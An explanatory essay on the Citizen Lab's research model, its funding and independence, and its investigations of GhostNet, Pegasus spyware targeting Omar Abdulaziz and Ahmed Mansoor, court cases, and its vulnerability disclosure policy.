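# Ronald Deibert's model of university-based research on technology for civil society

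## Deibert's proposal and its independence from states and companies

Ronald Deibert is a Canadian political scientist at the University of Toronto. In 2001 he founded the Citizen Lab, a research unit at the university's Munk School of Global Affairs & Public Policy that investigates how governments and companies use digital technology against civil society. Civil society here means journalists, activists, dissidents, human rights defenders and non-governmental groups, who act outside the state and business. The lab is best known for its work on mercenary spyware, software that private firms make and sell to governments for secretly taking over phones and computers. The most famous example is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. The lab has also measured internet censorship, examined the security of popular apps and analysed surveillance law. On its *Who We Are* page, the lab puts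 its output at more than 180 reports.

The lab calls its approach mixed methods. The Munk School's *Citizen Lab* page describes a combination of political science, law, computer science and area studies (detailed knowledge of a region). One researcher may scan servers or examine a phone while others interview the phone's owner, read the relevant statutes and work out who in that country would want to spy on the owner. The group is small for the work it takes on. Deibert put its size at 45 people in 2023, including fellows, part-time researchers and administrators.

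### From satellites to servers

Deibert's idea for the lab came from arms control. Eight or nine years before proposing it, he spent a long period at Canada's foreign ministry, studying how commercial satellites could help verify from outside whether states were keeping arms agreements. In The Record's *The Citizen Lab's director dissects spyware and the 'proliferating' market for it*, he gives the example of a nuclear test ban, if one ever came about. He was less interested in the weapons than in the global system of sensors that could detect a government's violations. In AP's *Insider Q&A: Internet Guardian Ron Deibert of Citizen Lab* (2022), he recalls wondering why nobody did something similar in the public interest, on behalf of journalists and human rights activists.

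The method came from a student, a self-taught hacker, who used it around 2000 for one of Deibert's courses. The student connected to proxy servers in China, which relay a user's traffic so that the user sees the web as it appears there, and systematically compared the results with what loaded in Toronto. In an interview with the Ontario broadcaster TVO, reposted as humanrightsdefenders.blog's *In-depth interview with Ron Deibert, Citizen Lab's founder* (2021), Deibert explained that people at the time assumed China censored the internet but had very little evidence of it. The student's method was an inexpensive way to collect that evidence.

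When the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, asked Deibert if he wanted to do a project on information technology and international security, he pitched a lab that would act as "counterintelligence for global civil society". A state's counter-intelligence service detects and exposes spying on that state, and Deibert proposed to do the same for people who have no security agency to protect them. He told AP this was "hubris at the time". The lab's early work was mostly scanning networks for censorship, and its first big espionage case, GhostNet, came only in 2009. His forecast of how governments would use the internet was more accurate than his description of the lab. In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's 2023 interview *Things Are About to Get Worse*, he says he told Ford that governments would use the internet to watch dissidents and block websites, when many people expected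 it to make societies more democratic.

The analogy with arms control is useful, but it fails in two ways. Parties to an arms treaty have agreed to limits, and often to inspection. No government has agreed to let Deibert's lab check its conduct online, so the lab has to take its standard from elsewhere, chiefly from human rights law. Arms control verification is also meant to reassure each party that the other is probably complying if the sensors detect nothing. Deibert makes no such claim for the lab's instruments. When The Record asked what share of infections the lab detects, he said, "It's partial, it's never comprehensive." A positive finding can therefore be very strong evidence, but the absence of one is little reason to think a government is behaving well. This difference matters for anyone who wants to use the lab as a model for independent audits, in which people examine a technology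 without being controlled by its maker or its government users.

### Why a university

Deibert now calls the field digital accountability research. Anstis, Dalek and Deibert (2024), who all work at the lab, define it in *The Ethical and Legal Dilemmas of Digital Accountability Research* as research that uses evidence to find and publicise the dangers that digital technology poses to civil society. They define the researchers more narrowly, as scholars and people from civil society groups who are "independent of both governments and private corporations". An analyst at a security company who traces the same spyware through the same servers as these researchers would not qualify, however good the analysis. Anyone who claims to be a digital accountability researcher should therefore be able to explain how they are independent.

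A university suits this work partly because it offers both expertise and ethical oversight. Deibert, a political scientist, lacked the technical skills himself, but on a campus he could find computer scientists and lawyers. A university also has a research ethics board, which must approve research involving people and checks for consent and possible harm. Deibert told GIJN that he admires Bellingcat, the open-source investigation group, but that a university lab is less free in its methods because it must put any that involve human subjects through review. Anstis and colleagues count the board as an independent check on researchers who might otherwise have none.

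Companies can also put legal pressure on the lab. In October 2015 it reported that internet filters made by Netsweeper, a company in Waterloo, Ontario, were helping one side in Yemen's war to censor the web. In January 2016 Netsweeper sued Deibert and the university for defamation, seeking more than $3.5 million. It dropped the case that April. In *Statement of Ronald J. Deibert*, a submission to a Canadian immigration tribunal, Deibert (2021) calls the episode costly and "extremely stressful". The lab could not report on Netsweeper during the litigation, but it published several more reports on the company afterwards. A small charity without a university's legal support might well have stopped its work on the company at the first legal threat.

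Academic freedom, the convention that a university does not dictate what its professors study or conclude, gives a different kind of protection. It matters most when the lab investigates institutions in its own country. The lab has published criticism of Canada's federal government, police and intelligence agencies, and its director has held a post at the university since 1996. This protection varies by country, and in Citizen Lab's *Meet the Man Hunting Spies in Your Smartphone* (2026) Deibert doubts that such a lab could exist in the United States at present.

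The university protects the lab from lawsuits, but its rules also left the lab dependent on Deibert. A professor must be responsible for a grant, and in 2021 he was the only professor in the lab. "I'm the weakest link," he said in the interview on humanrightsdefenders.blog, adding that the lab would fall apart if something happened to him.

The last reason is that the lab has no product to sell. Deibert told GIJN that its people "are not doing this for money, or on behalf of corporations or governments". The lab does receive funding for its work.

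### Who pays

The lab states in *Who We Are* that it "operates independent of government and corporate interests". The same page lists fifteen funders, most of them private foundations. Two are Canadian public bodies, the International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC). One is a company, Psiphon Inc. Deibert's team incubated the censorship-circumvention tool of the same name, which has operated independently since about 2009. The lab lists a 2014 grant from Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, among its awards. It also thanks HYAS, VirusTotal, Cisco's AMP Threat Grid team and other firms for donated investigative tools.

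The lab marks only three of the fifteen funders as current or ongoing: Ford, which has given money since 2001, the MacArthur Foundation and the Open Society Foundations. It gives no dates or amounts for the others, so readers cannot tell how much Psiphon gave or when the lab last received public money. Citizen Lab's older *Projects* page also named the SecDev Group as a funder and thanked Palantir for software. Palantir sells data-analysis tools to armed forces and intelligence agencies, which makes it an awkward benefactor for this lab. Neither company is on the current list.

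Deibert openly told the tribunal that the university funds the lab and that "various government and private funding institutions" have supported it. His claim that the lab is independent makes more sense if it means that no funder controls what the lab investigates, concludes or publishes, since it would be false if it meant that the lab takes no public or corporate money. He seems to mean this when he tells AP that the lab is "beholden to no one".

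Such a statement is an assurance, which is weaker than a rule. A rule might name the kinds of money the lab refuses, cap any one donor's share of its funding, or set out what happens when an investigation leads to a donor. Neither the funding page nor Deibert's remarks to AP and GIJN include such a rule.

The remaining evidence is the lab's conduct, which is decent evidence of its independence from government. The lab took money from federal bodies and still published critical reports on automated decision-making in Canada's immigration system in 2018 and on algorithmic policing in 2020. The evidence of its independence from companies is thinner. The lab has exposed flaws in Apple's and Zoom's software, but neither company is among its listed donors. A damaging report on a company that supplies the lab's tools would be a better test.

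The lab may also depend more on companies' tools and warnings than on its funders' money. It would lose an instrument if a company withdrew a donated tool, and it relies on companies for leads. Apple, WhatsApp and Google now warn users whom they believe spyware operators have targeted, and Deibert told iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation, in 2026 that such a warning is usually the best sign that something is going on. He says the companies began the practice at the lab's urging. Even so, a company that stopped sending warnings would harm the lab's casework more than most of its funders could by leaving. Funders can still influence what a field studies without changing its findings, as when Ford came to Deibert with a topic already in mind.

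### The study of 700 threat reports

The main evidence that it matters in practice who does the research comes from *A tale of two cybers*, in which Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay studied threat reports. In these public reports, security firms and research groups describe a hacking campaign, its victims and sometimes who was behind it. Scholars and officials get much of what they know about state hacking from these reports, and firms write most of them.

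The argument starts from incentives. A security firm gives its public reports away in order to sell fuller reports to subscribers, and protection services on top. A report advertises best when the attack is technically novel, the victim important and the attacker notorious. A zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of it or has a fix, makes excellent material. A Tibetan activist who typed a password into a fake login page does not, and could not afford the product anyway. From this the authors drew three hypotheses about commercial reports:

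- They under-report threats to civil society.
- Their coverage leans towards victims in the richer countries of the Global North.
- They favour operations attributed to the main adversaries of a North American audience, namely Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

The study tested these against a collection of the available public reports on targeted digital threats from 2009 to 2018, 629 from firms and 71 from independent research centres, each coded by victim, place and suspected attacker. Threats to civil society appeared in 82 (13%) of the commercial reports, as the main subject in 22, a secondary subject in 30 and a passing mention in 30. Only eight commercial reports tracked the targeted use of commercial spyware, and two of those mentioned civil society.

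Spyware was spreading quickly. The Citizen Lab's scans found its infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 in 2018. Such scans search for command-and-control servers, which send orders to infected devices and receive the data taken from them. Researchers recognise a server by its fingerprint, a distinctive pattern in how it responds. A match suggests which government is a customer but does not identify the people under surveillance.

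The commercial reports on civil society recorded no operations in Africa or South America except three in Egypt. The independent centres, with about a ninth as many reports, recorded twelve cases in five African countries and six in Latin America. The firms attributed 35 of 40 campaigns against civil society to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six to those three states and eleven to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

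It is unclear how much the 13% proves. The paper set out in advance that a small proportion would confirm its first hypothesis and a majority would refute it. That test is generous to the hypothesis because nobody knows what share of all targeted hacking is aimed at civil society. If the true share were 13%, the firms would be reporting it faithfully. In the geographical results, China had the most commercial reports of civil society victims, with 25, which hardly suggests a lean towards the Global North. The paper explains this by its third hypothesis, that firms like to write about strategic rivals. This may be right, but it means that a result that would otherwise weaken one hypothesis is used to support another.

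The case studies are more convincing because the firms' reports can be compared with their own data. APT28 is a hacking group that American prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. In 2016 the security company SecureWorks examined one of the group's phishing campaigns, which used fake messages to trick people into giving up their passwords, and found that 36% of the targets belonged to civil society. Yet of 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority.

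Another case concerns Tropic Trooper, a group that had attacked governments and companies in Asia as well as Tibetan activists. Five commercial reports covered the group, and none mentioned activists. One, by Trend Micro, listed a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name among its technical indicators but did not discuss what that implied. Another, by PwC, cited the Citizen Lab's earlier research on the same group but left out the Tibetans, an omission that is hard to attribute to ignorance.

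Maschmeyer and colleagues concede that counting reports cannot show why firms chose as they did. They call their statistics a hoop test, which a theory must pass but which does not rule out rival theories. One rival is that firms see what happens on their customers' networks, and activists are seldom customers. That would produce much the same gap even if firms did not choose cases by what sells. Maschmeyer and colleagues also grant that independent centres have their own selection bias, because they look for attacks on civil society. The centres' 71 reports therefore reveal things missing from the firms' 629, but they are not a representative sample either.

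Deibert was also assessing his own field. All three of the paper's case studies begin from Citizen Lab reports, and it ends with a call for foundations to support more independent research. Five of the paper's six funders (Ford, MacArthur, Oak, Open Society and Sigrid Rausing) are also on the lab's list of funders. The authors declare no conflict of interest. They did publish their dataset, so sceptical readers can recode it.

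Even taken at face value, the results support only the part of Deibert's case that concerns independence from the market. The authors present no data on independence from states. They argue that governments cannot fill the gap because state security agencies are the main threat to the people in question. The counts also don't favour universities in particular, because the authors group the lab with organisations that are not universities, such as Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group with a helpline for activists.

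Deibert took the argument to the industry in October 2026. Citizen Lab's *News* page announced him as a keynote speaker at SecTor, a security conference in Toronto, on October 7. Two days later Potter (2026), in *The threat intelligence industry has a blind spot*, summarised his message: commercial threat reports overlook attacks on civil society and leave buyers with an incomplete picture. The paper's concern had mostly been for scholars, policy-makers and activists. Adding buyers is shrewd, because only their displeasure would cost the vendors money. However, the paper's counts stop in 2018, and some large companies have changed their behaviour since. Microsoft worked with the lab in 2021 to expose flaws that the spyware firm Candiru was exploiting, and Apple began notifying Pegasus victims that November. A new count could show whether the security vendors have changed as well.

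## How technical and field evidence are combined in GhostNet and the Abdulaziz case

Crete-Nishihata, Deibert and Senft (2013) argue in *Not by Technical Means Alone* that researchers need technical measurements to study censorship and other information controls, but that measurements alone do not explain why a government imposes the controls or what effects they have. Deibert's student could show that China blocked a site. To learn who wanted it blocked, and whether its readers gave up or found a way around the block, researchers have to know something about the country and talk to people there.

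In espionage cases, fieldwork can also lead researchers to technical evidence. The GhostNet investigators started with people who suspected spying and traced it to the attackers' servers. In the Abdulaziz case, the lab started with servers and then found the person being spied on.

### GhostNet

The Information Warfare Monitor was a joint venture of the Citizen Lab and the SecDev Group, a think tank in Ottawa. From June 2008 to March 2009 it investigated alleged Chinese spying on Tibetan exiles, who had complained of malicious software since 2002. The lead field researcher had worked with Tibetans for years. The Tibetan government in exile and the Dalai Lama's private office let the team examine their computers.

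The Information Warfare Monitor's *Tracking GhostNet* (2009) describes how the researchers first interviewed officials in Dharamsala, the Indian town where the exile government sits. They asked about suspected leaks and looked for explanations other than hacking. They then ran Wireshark, a program that records a computer's network traffic, on selected machines. In the Dalai Lama's office they had time for only one of 23 computers, so they asked the staff which machines had inexperienced users or sensitive files. This was a sensible way to find malware quickly, but the researchers could not use the result to estimate how many of the other 22 computers were infected.

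The chosen computer was in contact with control servers in China. The researchers watched it upload several documents, including a list of thousands of email addresses and a paper on the negotiating position of the Dalai Lama's envoy to Beijing.

The team also heard about a young woman who had worked for Drewla, a Tibetan group that chats online with people in mainland China. Chinese officers detained her for two months while she was on her way home to Tibet, and showed her transcripts of her chats going back years. The team could not have learned this from traffic records. But the story does not show that GhostNet's operators were involved, since the officers could have got the transcripts by monitoring a chat service.

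In Toronto, Nart Villeneuve of the Citizen Lab led the second phase. The researchers guessed file names on a server that appeared in the captured traffic and found the unsecured web-based control panel from which the attackers ran their network. Four servers, three in China and one in the United States, hosted 26 copies of the panel, and each copy listed the infected computers that had connected to it. The computer from the Dalai Lama's office was among those listed, which linked the field data to the wider network.

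The team also deliberately infected one of its own computers and used the attackers' panel to make it download gh0st RAT, a freely available program for controlling computers remotely. Someone using an internet connection on Hainan, an island in southern China, then began sending commands to the infected computer.

After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. They labelled 397 as high-value, mostly because they seemed to belong to ministries, embassies or international organisations. (The report gives this as 26.7% of the total, but it is 31%.) The identifications vary in quality. Internet registration records confirmed some of them, including an unclassified NATO computer. Others, such as 74 machines attributed to the oil company PetroVietnam, rested only on the computer's name, which an owner can set to anything.

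The evidence that the network existed was very strong, but the evidence about who ran it was circumstantial. The team thought the Chinese state was the most obvious candidate. Many victims mattered to China's policy on Tibet, Taiwan or its southern neighbours, and Hainan has a Chinese signals intelligence base. But the Hainan connections could have come from hijacked machines relaying someone else's traffic. The team also considered criminals who sold what they stole, patriotic hackers and another state. The pattern of victims could also have been a coincidence, since malware that spreads through email contacts will pass from one diplomat to the next.

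The Information Warfare Monitor concluded that it did not know the attackers' identity or motive. China denied involvement, and the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, records that nobody found a conclusive link to the Chinese government. Knowledge of the region made the Chinese state seem a likelier beneficiary, but investigators could not use it to tell whether the attacker was an intelligence agency or a freelancer who sold to one.

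### From Pegasus servers to a student in Quebec

The lab had to infer where Pegasus victims were, because the spyware's operators did not leave lists of them open on the web. In August 2016 its researchers obtained a copy of the spyware by clicking on a link that an operator had texted to Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates. They recorded how the servers behind the link behaved, then scanned the internet and found 237 servers that behaved the same way.

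According to Citizen Lab's *Hide and Seek* (2018), NSO Group apparently took these servers down before the lab published its findings. A few came back within weeks, but they no longer matched the lab's fingerprint. That fingerprint had relied on decoy pages, harmless-looking web pages that the servers showed to unexpected visitors, and NSO had removed them. The lab built a new fingerprint from how the servers set up encrypted connections and relayed traffic.

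Between August 2016 and August 2018, Citizen Lab found 1,091 internet addresses that matched its fingerprint for Pegasus servers, and 1,014 domain names that pointed to them. The lab used a technique it calls Athena to sort most of these into 36 groups. Each group probably belonged to one government customer, though the lab said some might be test or demonstration systems. One operator, which the lab named KINGDOM, had already sent Pegasus links to Yahya Assiri, a Saudi dissident in London, and to a researcher at Amnesty International.

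The lab then used DNS cache probing to find the infected phones. Before a phone can contact a domain name, it has to get the matching numerical address from a DNS server, usually its internet provider's. The server stores the address for a while, often some minutes, so that it can reuse it for other customers. An outsider can check whether the server already has the address stored, and if it does, one of the provider's customers has probably looked up that name recently. Infected phones regularly contact their command-and-control servers, so repeated hits on those servers' names suggest that an infected phone is using that provider.

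Such a hit can be false if the researchers' own query put the name in the server's memory, or if another researcher looked it up. The lab ran a 24-hour control experiment with randomly generated names that nobody else should have been looking up, and developed filtering rules that removed all the false hits. For the real study, it also required at least four valid responses for a name, and hits on both of an operator's presumed command-and-control domains. Because the lab fitted its rules to the control experiment, the absence of false hits there does not establish the error rate of the real study.

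The lab found suspected infections in 45 countries, belonging to 33 of the 36 operators. The operator KINGDOM had infections in 12 countries, including Canada. Citizen Lab's *The Kingdom Came to Canada* (2018) describes what looked like a single device in Quebec moving between Vidéotron, a home internet provider, and RISQ, a network that serves the province's universities. The device moved in the evenings and during the summer, an unusual pattern for a student.

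The researchers could not identify the infected person from technical data alone. Since KINGDOM seemed to work for Saudi Arabia, they contacted members of the Saudi community in Quebec and looked for someone whose habits matched the infection's movements between networks. The one match was Omar Abdulaziz, a student with asylum in Canada who made a popular YouTube show mocking the Saudi government. He had Vidéotron at home and went to an evening activity on campus, where his iPhone used RISQ. On two days, the times of the activity and of his return home matched the infection's moves between the two networks.

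The researchers then looked through his text messages. One looked like a delivery notice from DHL and had arrived on a day he had ordered something from Amazon. Its link led to a domain that the lab had already identified as part of Pegasus.

Citizen Lab concluded with "high confidence" that Pegasus had infected Abdulaziz's phone, though it said it had no forensic data from the phone to prove this and could not prove that he had clicked the link. If the infected phone belonged to someone else, that person must have lived in an area served by Vidéotron, about 20 minutes from a RISQ site, and gone to that site at the same times as Abdulaziz on the same two evenings. They must also have mattered enough to the operator to justify an expensive licence. The lab knew of nobody else who met these conditions.

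Matching movements on two evenings are limited evidence, and Abdulaziz's Saudi nationality adds little because the researchers had searched only among Saudis. The text message adds much more because they found it after matching his movements. The main remaining doubt is whether KINGDOM failed to infect Abdulaziz but infected someone else with the same schedule. That seems unlikely, but only evidence from the phone could have ruled it out.

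### The link to Jamal Khashoggi

The lab published its findings on October 1, 2018. The journalist Jamal Khashoggi was seized and killed at the Saudi consulate in Turkey the next day, according to Deibert's testimony to Canadian MPs, posted on openparliament.ca. Deibert told The Record that he learned Abdulaziz and Khashoggi had been confidants planning pro-democracy activism together only when Abdulaziz wrote to him that Khashoggi was missing.

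An operator with access to Abdulaziz's phone could have read those plans. Deibert says "we just don't know" how far the surveillance influenced the decision to kill Khashoggi. The lab also does not know what happened to Khashoggi's own devices, which his fiancée gave to Turkish intelligence. In January 2019 NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, told the Israeli news site Ynet that nobody had used the company's technology on Khashoggi. Even if that is true, it is still unknown what the operator learned from Abdulaziz's phone.

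### What phones and interviews add

Unlike a network scan, a forensic examination of a phone starts with a known person and, when it works, shows when the attack happened. Deibert told The Record that the lab can usually see a hack "right down to the second". Researchers can then ask the victim what they were doing and whom they were meeting at that moment, which may reveal why someone wanted to listen. Network scans can connect the phone to an operator, and through that operator to other victims.

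Forensic evidence is also incomplete, because spyware makers try to remove traces of infection and the lab examines only the phones of people who enrol in its studies. A clean result may mean that nobody attacked the phone or that the spyware deleted itself.

The university's ethics board reviews the lab's interviews and phone examinations. Abdulaziz agreed to let the lab name him, despite the stigma that targets can face. However, the lab had followed his movements between home and campus before it knew who he was, so it could not ask for his consent first.

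Interviews also provide evidence of harm. Abdulaziz said the Saudi authorities had threatened to jail his brother unless Abdulaziz stopped tweeting about Saudi Arabia's dispute with Canada. Later in August 2018, they arrested two of his brothers and several friends. He believed the aim was to silence him. The researchers could describe the spyware as part of this pressure campaign, but they had no evidence that information from his phone had led to the arrests.

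Aljizawi (2025), a researcher at the lab, said in written testimony that the case prompted the lab to study how digital threats affect exiled dissidents more generally. A later Citizen Lab report used interviews with targets in Canada to examine the political, legal and psychological effects, which a scan cannot measure.

### Probing other people's computers

In both investigations, the researchers used computers that did not belong to them. Anstis and colleagues say that researchers should use such machines cautiously and avoid harming them or disturbing other users. They add that ethical researchers often make it a rule not to circumvent security measures, which is also illegal in some countries.

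The GhostNet investigation comes close to that line. The control panels were unprotected, but the team had to guess where they were. It acknowledged that it could then "view and control the network". The only command the team describes sending went to its own infected computer.

One problem with the Pegasus study is that it used devices whose owners had not agreed to take part. Some internet providers let only their own customers query their DNS servers, so Citizen Lab sent its queries through open forwarders, which are devices such as badly configured home routers that pass on queries from anyone. Each scan used about 38,000 of them. The lab considered whether the owners might face costs, slower connections or warnings from their providers, and judged all three unlikely. It sent each device less than one request a second and requested only answers the DNS servers had already stored.

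Whether this circumvents a security measure is debatable. The lab broke no passwords and learned only that somebody on a network had looked up a domain name. But the person who first presented the technique in 2004 considered it bad for security and privacy and wanted providers to block it. The lab argues that the risk is tiny and the public interest large, which is convincing for a list of spyware domains. The argument would be much weaker for ordinary websites, because the same queries could reveal what people on a small network read.

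### How far the results can be trusted

Deibert's warning that Citizen Lab's coverage is partial applies to both kinds of evidence. The lab sees only some victims' phones, and it does not know what share of DNS queries its probing can observe. That share could differ greatly between countries, and the lab did not probe mainland China. A country missing from the list of 45 may have had many infections. A country may also be listed by mistake, because a phone using a VPN or satellite connection can appear to be in the wrong country. The method can confirm individual cases, but it cannot estimate how common spyware is or rank countries by how much they have.

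NSO called the list of countries inaccurate and said it did not operate in many of them. The lab replied that it had listed the suspected locations of infected phones, not of customers, and that at least ten operators seemed to be spying across borders. NSO also said Pegasus was designed not to work in the United States. The lab answered that Mansoor's link had infected the lab's test phone there in 2016. That infection disproves NSO's claim for the 2016 version of Pegasus, but not necessarily for later versions.

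The lab keeps its exact fingerprints secret, so outsiders cannot simply repeat the scans. This makes checks by others especially valuable. The mobile security firm Lookout told Vice that it could not confirm every country on the list but had itself detected more than 100 Pegasus infections.

### The Al-Masarir judgment

Citizen Lab's evidence faced a more demanding check in court. In January 2026 the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay £3,025,662.83 to Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in Britain. The award, most of it for lost future earnings according to LBC, covered the hacking of his two iPhones in June 2018 and a physical assault in London that August. In *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the judge, Saini (2026), based the hacking findings primarily on evidence from Bill Marczak, the Citizen Lab researcher who had also worked on the Abdulaziz case.

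Marczak's evidence again came from both phones and networks. Al-Masarir had received three texts with links to domains that the lab attributed to KINGDOM. One of the texts was a DHL notice almost identical to one Abdulaziz received the same day. Neither of Al-Masarir's iPhones would install a system update, although both had enough storage and a working connection. Pegasus is known to disable updates. DNS probing showed that at least one device on BT's network had been contacting KINGDOM's servers in July, August and September 2018, when Al-Masarir's phones were using BT wifi.

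BT has millions of customers, so this network match is much less specific than the one in Quebec, and the texts and blocked updates mattered more as evidence. To connect KINGDOM to the Saudi state, Saini relied on NSO's statements that it sells only to states, evidence that Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017, and the Saudi connections of all six publicly known targets. He found a "compelling basis" for concluding that Saudi Arabia or its agents were behind the hacking.

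However, Saudi Arabia did not take part in the 2026 hearing. Saini assessed the evidence himself, but nobody was there to challenge it. He gave summary judgment, which a court can do without a trial if the other side has no real prospect of success.

Saudi Arabia's lawyers had challenged the same evidence in 2022, arguing that Al-Masarir had not shown who was responsible. They offered two statements from their solicitor and no direct witnesses. Another judge, Julian Knowles, found it more likely than not that spyware had infected the phones and that Saudi Arabia was responsible. Saudi Arabia appealed on state immunity but did not contest these findings of fact.

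Marczak faced a tougher examination in a 2021 family case about the ruler of Dubai, when a barrister questioned him over two days on his evidence that Pegasus had infected the phones of the ruler's former wife and her associates. The judge, Andrew McFarlane, detected no attempt to "stretch the science to fit a pre-determined conclusion". He accepted that there was strong evidence that three phones had been hacked and that three others probably had been. The judge's findings support Marczak's credibility and general method, but the case did not test the evidence about Al-Masarir.

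Victims elsewhere may not get such a hearing. In 2017 an American appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune from a similar spyware claim because the wrong had not occurred entirely in the United States. By contrast, Knowles ruled in the 2022 High Court of Justice case *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* that British law requires a claimant to show only that an act in Britain was a real cause of the injury, even if the operator sent the commands from abroad.

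## What is disclosed and what is withheld in the Mansoor and Catalan cases

The barrister in the Dubai case could question Marczak for two days, but how much readers of the lab's reports can check depends on what it publishes. The lab publishes a good deal, but it keeps some evidence secret and gives other findings to software companies first. It was already doing both in 2016, when it investigated an attack on Ahmed Mansoor.

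### The messages to Ahmed Mansoor

Attackers had already targeted Mansoor, the activist in the United Arab Emirates, with spyware from two other companies, FinFisher in 2011 and Hacking Team in 2012. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) reports that he received text messages on August 10 and 11, 2016, each with a link and a promise of "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons. He did not click the links and sent screenshots to the lab.

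The researchers recognised the domain in the link. They had mapped 237 servers they connected to NSO Group while tracking another group that attacked critics of the UAE government, and this domain led to one of those servers. They had found links to the same servers on Twitter, but none still worked. Spyware operators often disable a link after one click or a short time, so Mansoor's caution may have kept his link working.

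The researchers reset an iPhone 5 to its factory settings and typed the link into its Safari browser. The phone ran the same version of Apple's iOS software as Mansoor's iPhone 6. A blank page appeared, and after about ten seconds Safari closed. Nothing else happened on the screen, but the researchers captured the files the server was sending to the phone.

With the security firm Lookout, they found that the attack used three zero-days. The first, in the part of Safari that displays web pages, let a website run the attacker's code. The second revealed where the kernel, the core of the operating system, was in the phone's memory. The third gave the code control of the kernel, which it used to switch off the check that stops an iPhone from running unapproved software. The phone then installed Pegasus, which could record calls, read messages and listen through the microphone.

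The lab contacted Apple on August 15, five days after the first message, and gave it the captured files. Apple released its fix, iOS 9.3.5, on August 25. Apple's notice, reproduced in AusCERT's *ESB 2016.2039* (2016), credits Citizen Lab and Lookout. The lab timed its report to appear with the patch. The report is dated August 24, but Munk School (2016) announced its publication on August 25. Apple fixed the same flaws on its Mac computers on September 1.

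Citizen Lab named the UAE government as the likely operator but withheld the malicious files "to protect the integrity of ongoing investigations". It also withheld the full list of domain names because some "may have been used in legitimate law enforcement operations".

The lab withheld the domains to protect police operations, but it helped Apple block an exploit that the police might have been using. The lab expected NSO to develop new exploits, so a police force that lost this one could hope for a replacement. By contrast, a suspect who found a published domain in an old text message would learn that the police were after him.

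### The 45-day rule

Citizen Lab's *Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities*, last updated on November 19, 2020, commits the lab to "generally" telling the software's maker, or another appropriate party, about a flaw as quickly as possible and before the public. A company that responds has 45 calendar days from the first alert to fix the flaw, after which the lab aims to publish the details whether or not it has been fixed. The current version, *Security Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, has the same terms. They are stricter than those of the security company Trail of Bits, whose *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 90 days, as Google's Project Zero does.

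The lab may shorten or extend the 45-day deadline, for example if the company has already disclosed the flaw, patched it or denied that it exists, or if the lab sees attackers exploiting it. The policy does not specify which of these would shorten the deadline and which would extend it. The lab usually finds a zero-day because somebody has used it against a victim, so the exception for active exploitation will often apply, and in spyware cases the 45 days are closer to a guideline than a limit. The policy has no exception for police investigations.

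Reporting flaws to Apple did become routine. In a letter to members of the European Parliament (MEPs), Ferris and Deibert (2022) say the lab gave Apple a sample of another NSO exploit in 2021, which led to another patch. By April 2022 the lab had also reported HOMAGE, an exploit it found during its Catalan investigation, although it thought Apple might already have fixed the flaw.

### When a patch may disrupt a lawful investigation

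A patch protects everyone who installs it, including people whom the police have good reason to watch. Anstis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who report a flaw may disrupt a legitimate investigation that relies on it. Researchers run the same risk when they tell someone that spyware has infected their phone.

They argue that researchers should put the public's digital security first if the targeting would probably violate human rights law. Their example is the targeting of a journalist or human rights defender when researchers have no reasonable basis to think that the surveillance is prescribed by law, legitimate, necessary and proportionate. They add that states face little oversight when they use spyware and seldom inform the people they spied on. Those people will therefore probably never find out unless researchers tell them.

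Under this test, the lab was clearly right to warn Mansoor. The UAE had jailed him in 2011 after he supported a pro-democracy petition, which is no ground for taking over his phone. The test is much less helpful in deciding whether to report the flaws, because it concerns the targeting of one man, while the patch blocked the exploit for every NSO customer, including any police force that was using it against a kidnapper with a judge's permission. The lab could not weigh such cases because it did not know about them.

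A better argument for telling Apple is that the flaws left everyone with an unpatched iPhone open to attack, while the police have other ways to investigate a suspect. That argument would hold even if Mansoor had been a criminal.

It also makes the question of who may apply the test less pressing for patches. Researchers need no special authority to tell a company that its product is faulty, and the company decides what to do about it. Warning a possible suspect is harder to justify, because the researchers are judging whether surveillance is necessary and proportionate after hearing only one side. A judge who approved the surveillance would have seen evidence that they had not. A university ethics board can't fill this gap, because it doesn't see the state's secret files either. But it would be unwise to leave the test to the state alone, because a government that spies on its critics will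 say it had good reasons.

Anstis and colleagues want researchers to develop international norms modelled on the Berkeley Protocol, which is guidance from the United Nations and the University of California, Berkeley on investigations that use open sources. Shared norms would make researchers' decisions more consistent and easier to criticise, but would not give researchers access to the evidence behind a secret warrant.

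### Reviewing evidence in confidence

Another reason for the lab's secrecy is that a spyware company can change whatever makes its product detectable, as NSO did with its decoy pages. Anstis and colleagues argue that researchers can go on finding victims if they keep some technical evidence secret.

One proposal for evidence that readers cannot check is confidential peer review under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that an association of security response teams developed for sharing sensitive information. If a researcher marks a document TLP:RED, only the individual who receives it may read it. An outside expert can then examine forensic details that would help a spyware company if they were published.

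The labels determine who may read the evidence, but not who chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer must test or whether anyone publishes the result. At an academic journal, an editor usually chooses the reviewers. If the lab chooses its own and readers never see the reviews, they have to trust the lab about the review as well as the evidence. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it won't persuade people who already distrust the lab, and the lab faced many such people after it published its findings on Spain.

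### The Catalan report

In October 2017 the Catalan government held an independence referendum that Spain's Constitutional Court had ruled illegal. The Supreme Court later imprisoned several of those involved for sedition, and the Spanish government pardoned them in 2021. Citizen Lab's *CatalanGate*, published on April 18, 2022, lists at least 65 people targeted with mercenary spyware, mostly between 2017 and 2020. Nearly all were connected to the independence movement.

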